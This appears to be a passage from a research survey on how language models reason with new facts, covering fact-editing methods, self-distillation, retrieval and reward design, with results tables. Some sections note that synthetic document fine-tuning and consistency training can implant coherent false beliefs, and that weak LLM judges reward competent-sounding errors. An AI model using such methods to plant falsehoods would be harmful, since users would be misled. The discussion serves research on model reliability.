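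The table shows how often models both gave the right final answer and included every necessary fact in their reasoning. Each question came with only its own missing facts.

| Questions | Model | No facts supplied | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia facts | Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia facts | Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
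| Wikipedia facts | GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | Not tested |
| Programming | Llama 3.2 11B | 18.7% | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| Programming | Qwen3-8B | 27.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Programming | GPT-4.1-mini | 35.9% | 36.8% | Not tested |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.2 11B | 34.8% | 33.4% | 32.6% |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 70.7% | 68.7% |
| Mathematics | GPT-4.1-mini | 79.3% | 86.4% | Not tested |

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, supplying correct facts brought very large gains for Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini on Wikipedia questions, but fine-tuning Qwen on the same facts brought almost none. Most of Qwen's difficulty on these questions therefore came from getting the facts out of its weights. Feng and colleagues emphasise that supplying correct facts often helps little and can even make results worse, though most of the decreases are within the margin of error.

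The gains in programming were small for a different reason. Knowing how each function in a library works isn't enough to write a correct program. When OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had the missing facts in its prompt, it used all the necessary facts in 77.0% of cases, but it both used them all and produced a working program in only 40.6%. In mathematics, the models already knew many of the required steps, so there was less to gain.

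Irrelevant facts can bring the problem back. When Feng and colleagues put the missing facts for all 500 Wikipedia questions into the prompt at once, Qwen3-8B's score with extended reasoning fell from 73.6% to 11.2%. GPT-4.1-mini still scored 70.8%, so not all models have this weakness.

Feng and colleagues supplied only correct facts, so a model could do well by accepting whatever the prompt contained. A model that did this would also accept an impossible confidence interval or follow a dog's advice. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that models that score high on their test might be easier to mislead, and they recommend adding false and malicious statements to future versions.

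## Can models be trained to reason better with new facts?

If a model fails to use a new fact because its training never required it to, training that does require it should help. Researchers have built several methods on this idea, and the results help test explanations for the gap. However, a method can also raise a score by putting the test answers into the training text, so the results need careful interpretation. Most of these methods also assume that the new fact is true, so they don't improve a model's ability to judge which facts are true.

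### Training on consequences

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, made a model work out the consequences of a statement and then trained it on them. Their method has four steps:

1. Start from a seed statement, which can come from a person or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write some statements that the seed implies and some that contradict it.
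3. Ask the model how likely each statement is to be true, including the seed. Then label every statement true or false, choosing the most probable set of labels that is consistent.
4. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

A set of labels is consistent if a true seed always comes with true implications and false contradictions. If the seed is false, the other statements can have any labels. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

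| Statement | Relation to the seed | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes normally bake at 450 °F | Seed | 0.6 |
| Most bakers set their ovens to 450 °F for cakes | Implied by it | 0.2 |
| Most cake recipes call for 350 °F | Contradicts it | 0.9 |

If the seed is true, the only consistent set of labels has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the best set has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The method therefore rejects the seed, even though the model assigned the seed alone a 0.6 probability of being true.

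The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with a collection of true and false claims. Using only seeds that the model had written, the method raised the model's accuracy at judging which claims were true from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the consistency check, accuracy was 77.5%. Training only on the seeds that the model already rated as likely gave 80.0%, so much of the gain didn't depend on drawing consequences. The scores varied by several points between runs. On pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, the model accepted both 19.2% of the time, down from 34.4%.

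To teach the model a new fact, the researchers used the fact as the seed and fixed its label as true. The third step then only discards statements that conflict with that fact. The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE questions that require chaining facts.

| Method | 10 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval (MeLLo) | 15.3% | 11.4% |
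| Training on implications | 20.0% | 8.1% |
| Training on implications drawn with related facts | 41.7% | 12.3% |

In the last row, the model first recalled other facts about the topic and then combined them with the new one. This helped a great deal with 10 facts and much less with 1,000, though the 10-fact test had only 30 questions.

The method also reduced the reversal curse. After training on the names of celebrities' parents, the model named the child when given the parent 48.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% after plain fine-tuning. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For descriptions of people, accuracy in the reverse direction reached only 10.7–15.7%.

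The results support the view that ordinary training on a new fact does not teach a model what follows from it. But the model did the reasoning while the fact was in its prompt, and fine-tuning only stored the conclusions. The same was true of the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data.

### Practice questions for each fact

Another approach trains a model on small problems that it can solve only by using the new fact. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, used a language model to write such problems for each edit. If the new fact is that someone is a citizen of Japan, the training text contains three kinds of material:

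- **Statements.** The fact itself, in several wordings.
- **Descriptions.** Three people wear red, blue and green, and the new citizen of Japan is the one in green. The model must complete "The country of citizenship of the person in green is".
- **Further steps.** A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. The model must say which page mentions this person's country.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, which keeps the answers to real test questions out of the practice text. The design came from an analysis of failures in two unedited models. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers detected the bridge entity at the last token of the question in 67.8% of the cases the model got right. They detected it there in only 17.7% of the cases where the model could never combine a particular second fact with any first one.

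On one version of MQuAKE, CaKE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on chained questions to 57.1%, compared with 24.6% for plain fine-tuning and 15.5% for ROME. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Part of CaKE's advantage came from better recall of the individual steps, which the model got right 90.1% of the time after CaKE and 64.7% after plain fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B recalled the individual steps more than 90% of the time after either method, and CaKE's lead on chained questions shrank to 13 points.

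Shi found that plain fine-tuning on six paraphrases of each fact scored 68% on two-hop MQuAKE questions with Llama 3 8B, only seven points below CaKE. CaKE's gains came entirely from questions whose answer was the newly taught word, which the training text already contained. On 25 such questions from RippleEdits, CaKE scored 96% with Qwen2.5-7B, against 76% for plain fine-tuning, but it had no advantage when the new fact was only an intermediate step toward the answer.

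The practice questions may explain this. In the task about clothes, the answer is "Japan", so the model gets more practice at saying the new word. In the task about the book, the model has to use Japan as an intermediate step, but the prompt supplies the page number. A question about Japan's prime minister requires the model to look up an old fact about Japan in its weights, and neither task requires this.

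Zhao and colleagues present other evidence that practice questions may be unnecessary. They identified the parts of a network that contributed most to answering a chained question, then trained only those parts on the new fact. GPT-2 Large scored 50.4% on chained questions after this training, compared with 35.0% after CaKE. Adding CaKE's practice data improved direct recall but reduced the chained-question score to 47.3%. In the larger GPT-J, the lead over CaKE was only three points. The researchers identified the relevant parts by chaining together facts from the benchmark itself, so their selection used some advance information about the kind of reasoning the test would require.

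### Stories and a teacher with the fact in its prompt

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) combined practice questions with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has more information. They used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which are much larger than the models in most earlier experiments.

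1. Google's Gemini 3 writes a short news story around each new fact.
2. The model being trained recalls related facts and writes dozens of questions that combine them with the new one. A filter removes questions that don't depend on the new fact.
3. A copy of the original model, the teacher, answers each question with the story in its prompt.
4. The student is another copy, with trainable adapters. It learns to give the teacher's answers, but in 90% of the training examples its prompt leaves out the story.

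Training reduces the difference between the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token:

KL divergence = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. If the teacher gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.5, and only one other word is possible, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when p and q are equal. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, rewards a model only for predicting the word in the training text.

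The researchers tested 38 realistic updates, such as a new head of government with an invented name, and 341 false claims from MQuAKE. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy on multi-step questions. The teacher's training answers contained either the final answer alone or the final answer with the teacher's written reasoning.

| Training | Realistic facts, direct | Realistic facts, chain of thought | False claims, direct | False claims, chain of thought |
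|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Self-distillation on direct questions, final answers | 88.7% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Self-distillation on multi-step questions, final answers | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
| Self-distillation on multi-step questions, with reasoning | Not reported | 89.8% | Not reported | 83.0% |

The second and third rows differ only in the practice questions, so the rise from 36.0% to 89.0% is good evidence that multi-step practice helped. It is less clear what the model learned. For the false claim that Martin Luther King Jr. is a citizen of Vietnam, the model wrote practice questions about the capital and official language of his country. MQuAKE also asks about capitals and official languages, so some test answers may have been in the training data. Scores stayed about the same when Gao and colleagues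 reworded the test questions, but rewording doesn't remove this overlap.

The realistic facts are also a weak test, because the answer is often the newly taught name, as when the question asks who is head of state in a former Estonian president's country. Even plain fine-tuning does well on such questions.

A better test used 32 questions that each required two or three of the new facts. For example, the model had to say who runs the city where Android's developer has its headquarters, after learning that Google had moved to New York and that the city had a new mayor. With a chain of thought, the model answered 99.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 84.4% after self-distillation on direct questions and 37.5% after plain fine-tuning. But when it learned the facts in five successive batches, it scored only 54.2%. A model that receives regular updates may therefore have trouble combining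 facts from different updates.

Shi also tested self-distillation on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, where it raised accuracy on the bridge questions from 30% to only 34–38%. Shi's version used about five questions per fact, compared with at least 25 in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. LEGIBLE did much better on the same test without any practice on multi-step questions, so such practice is evidently not the only way to make a new fact usable, at least when the model already knew the second fact.

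The methods also differ in how much computing time they need. Self-distillation took 0.1 to 0.6 GPU-hours per fact with Qwen3-32B and up to 1.1 with Llama 3.1 70B. At the MQuAKE claims' rate of 0.26 GPU-hours each, 1,000 facts would take 260 GPU-hours. Shi's method needed about 11 seconds per fact, but with much smaller models.

### When better use means less doubt

The model trained on final answers scored 89.0% on the false claims when it answered directly, but only 43.6% when it reasoned first. In some of these failures, it recalled the new claim, called it fictional and went back to what it knew before. The researchers treat this as a failure to learn the update. But one of the claims was that Japan's official language is Swedish, and a model with good judgement should doubt that.

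The stories helped remove this doubt. When the researchers gave the teacher a bare statement instead, it sometimes remarked in its reasoning that it had to accept the user's fact even if it conflicted with reality. A student trained on this reasoning scored 4.0% on the false claims with a chain of thought, compared with 83.0% when the teacher had read the stories. Students of the teacher that had read the stories learned to use claims such as baseball having been invented in Japan because the teacher had stopped questioning them, so the method does not distinguish corrections from convincing falsehoods.

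Stories and bare statements worked about equally well for direct answers about the realistic facts. The stories seem to have mattered most when the student learned from the teacher's written reasoning.

### Preparing a model to learn

A model could also learn in advance how to store facts in a usable form. Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *RECKONING*, trained a small GPT-2 model this way, using two nested loops. The inner loop takes a few ordinary fine-tuning steps on the facts behind a puzzle:

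θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − α × gradient of the next-word loss on the facts

Here θₙ stands for the weights after n steps and α for the step size. The model then answers a question about those facts without seeing them in its prompt. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights θ₀ so that the model answers correctly more often after the inner loop. It also trains the model to restate the facts, which improved its reasoning.

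On six-step puzzles about family relationships, the model answered 94.8% correctly, while a version fine-tuned to reason with the facts in its prompt answered 90.3% correctly. On a second set of puzzles, both scored over 97%, but a model that never saw the question scored about 65%.

The inner loop uses the same next-word loss as ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that this loss can store facts in a usable form if the starting weights are suitable. This counts against the idea that facts in the weights are inherently less usable than facts in a prompt. However, the model had only 124 million parameters, trained on the same kinds of puzzle it was tested on, and returned to its starting weights before each new set of facts. The experiment doesn't show that a general-purpose model could accumulate thousands of facts this way.

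### Leaving the fact out of the weights

Often the simplest remedy is retrieval, which means keeping new facts in a searchable store and adding the relevant ones to the prompt instead of training the model on them. The model no longer has to recall the fact from its weights, and the developer can delete a mistaken fact without retraining. The store can also record where each fact came from, which a model's weights often don't.

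Retrieval has to find the right facts first, and a multi-step question may not mention them. Suppose Lena Hart wrote a novel, and someone asks who governs the country of the novel's author. A search for the words in the question may miss a record about Hart, so the program must first find out that she wrote the novel and then search again. MeLLo does this by splitting a question into steps and searching at each one.

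How well MeLLo works depends heavily on the model. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it scored 16.0% on chained questions with Llama 3 8B and 9.9% with Llama 3 70B. The larger model also got only 8.6% of the individual steps right with MeLLo, compared with 76.8% without any editing. Such a large drop suggests the model didn't follow MeLLo's prompt format, so these scores don't show that retrieval can't work.

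Irrelevant facts also make reasoning harder. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to reason from prompts, but its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70.9% when they added irrelevant facts to the prompt. Some newer models handle irrelevant facts much better, as GPT-4.1-mini did in Feng and colleagues' experiment with the facts for 500 questions.

Longer prompts also require more compute for each answer. Gao and colleagues compared their trained model with a method that retrieves facts and adds worked examples. The retrieval method's prompts averaged 775 tokens, and the trained model's averaged 32. Training is therefore more worthwhile for facts that come up often, while retrieval is better for facts that change quickly or rarely matter.

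Retrieval does not make a model better at judging which claims are true. Slocum and colleagues' models tended to follow whatever a simulated web search returned, whether it was true or false. If a model that is good at using its prompt retrieves a false claim, it will apply that claim well.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can make training depend on whether an answer is right. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. In one common version, the size of each adjustment depends on:

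advantage = reward − average reward for the same problem

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

Fine-tuning on text uses a next-word loss, which rewards a model for reproducing a worked solution even if the solution is wrong. A checkable reward doesn't depend on how closely the reasoning resembles anyone's writing, so the model can discover methods that its training text doesn't contain. The model also gets credit for going back and correcting a mistake, as long as the final answer is right.

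Mathematics suits this kind of training because checking is easy and precise. A program can compare a number with the known solution, or a proof checker can verify that each line of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier lines, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and proof checkers had accepted some of those proofs.

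But a proof checker tests only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. If the premises include "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", the checker will accept a correct proof that her head of government is Japan's prime minister, even if Hart is not Japanese. So even the best training in mathematical reasoning does not teach a model to judge whether such premises are true.

### What could check an empirical claim?

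Developers can eventually check some claims about the world against what happens and use the result as a reward. They can score a weather forecast the next day, or run a chemical experiment that a model has proposed. This is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, and it doesn't work for most of what people ask models about, such as whether a Roman builder used a particular kind of concrete.

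The usual substitute is a list of questions with known answers. A developer can reward correct answers and also discourage guessing. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed does both, by charging t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and nothing for "I don't know", where t is the stated confidence threshold. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

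p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering raises a model's score on average only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 90%, a model that is 95% likely to be right gains an average of 0.5 points by answering, while one that is 80% likely to be right loses an average of 1 point.

A developer can instead ask the model for a confidence q between 0 and 1 and give a reward of 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model maximizes its average reward by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.76 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.60 if it reports 1.

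Rules like these can usefully teach a model how often it tends to be wrong about a kind of question without teaching it to recognise which particular claims are false. If 70% of a model's claims about little-known people are right, it can score well by giving each of them a confidence of 0.7. The rewards also depend on the list of answers being correct. If the list gives 450 °F as the normal temperature for baking cakes, training will reward the model for confidently repeating that error.

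No list can cover everything a model might write, so a developer may use a second language model as the judge, with or without access to a search engine. The judge's weaknesses then affect the reward. Pradhan and Goley's models gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones when the writing sounded competent. A judge with this weakness would teach another model to sound competent.

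Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning with a different reward to make a model follow false claims more often.

### Why consistency cannot replace a checker

Consistency is an attractive reward because a model can check its own answers for contradictions without an outside source. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiment, this checking made the model better at telling true claims from false ones. It worked because most of the model's beliefs were already correct, so a false claim tended to conflict with several true ones.

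Their mathematical analysis makes this condition explicit for a simplified version of the method, which trains on questions and answers without the consistency check. If at least 80% of the model's seed answers are right, and seeing a correct seed answer multiplies the probability of the right answer to a related question by at least 1.25 on average, the model is guaranteed to improve on that question. If fewer of the seed answers are right, a correct one has to raise that probability more.

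Synthetic document fine-tuning can undermine the condition by changing many related beliefs together. Suppose it has raised the model's probability for the false claim about baking cakes to 0.95, raised the statement about bakers to 0.9, and lowered the statement about recipes to 0.1. The most probable consistent set of labels that marks the claim true then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77, compared with 0.04 for the most probable set that marks it false. The method would label the false claim true and train the model on it again. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to teach a model consistent false facts.

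A better consistency check wouldn't solve this. Swapping "Norway" and "Japan" throughout a consistent set of claims produces another consistent set. Any reward that depends only on the logical relations between the claims must give both sets the same score. Similarly, Krestnikov's models learned coherent falsehoods as readily as the truth.

Developers can still use a contradiction to see where to look for errors, but they need other evidence to decide which claim is wrong. One source is a copy of the model from before it learned the new claim. That copy would still rate 450 °F as implausible for a cake, but it wouldn't help with a claim about Indonesia's plans in 2025 if its training data ended in 2024.
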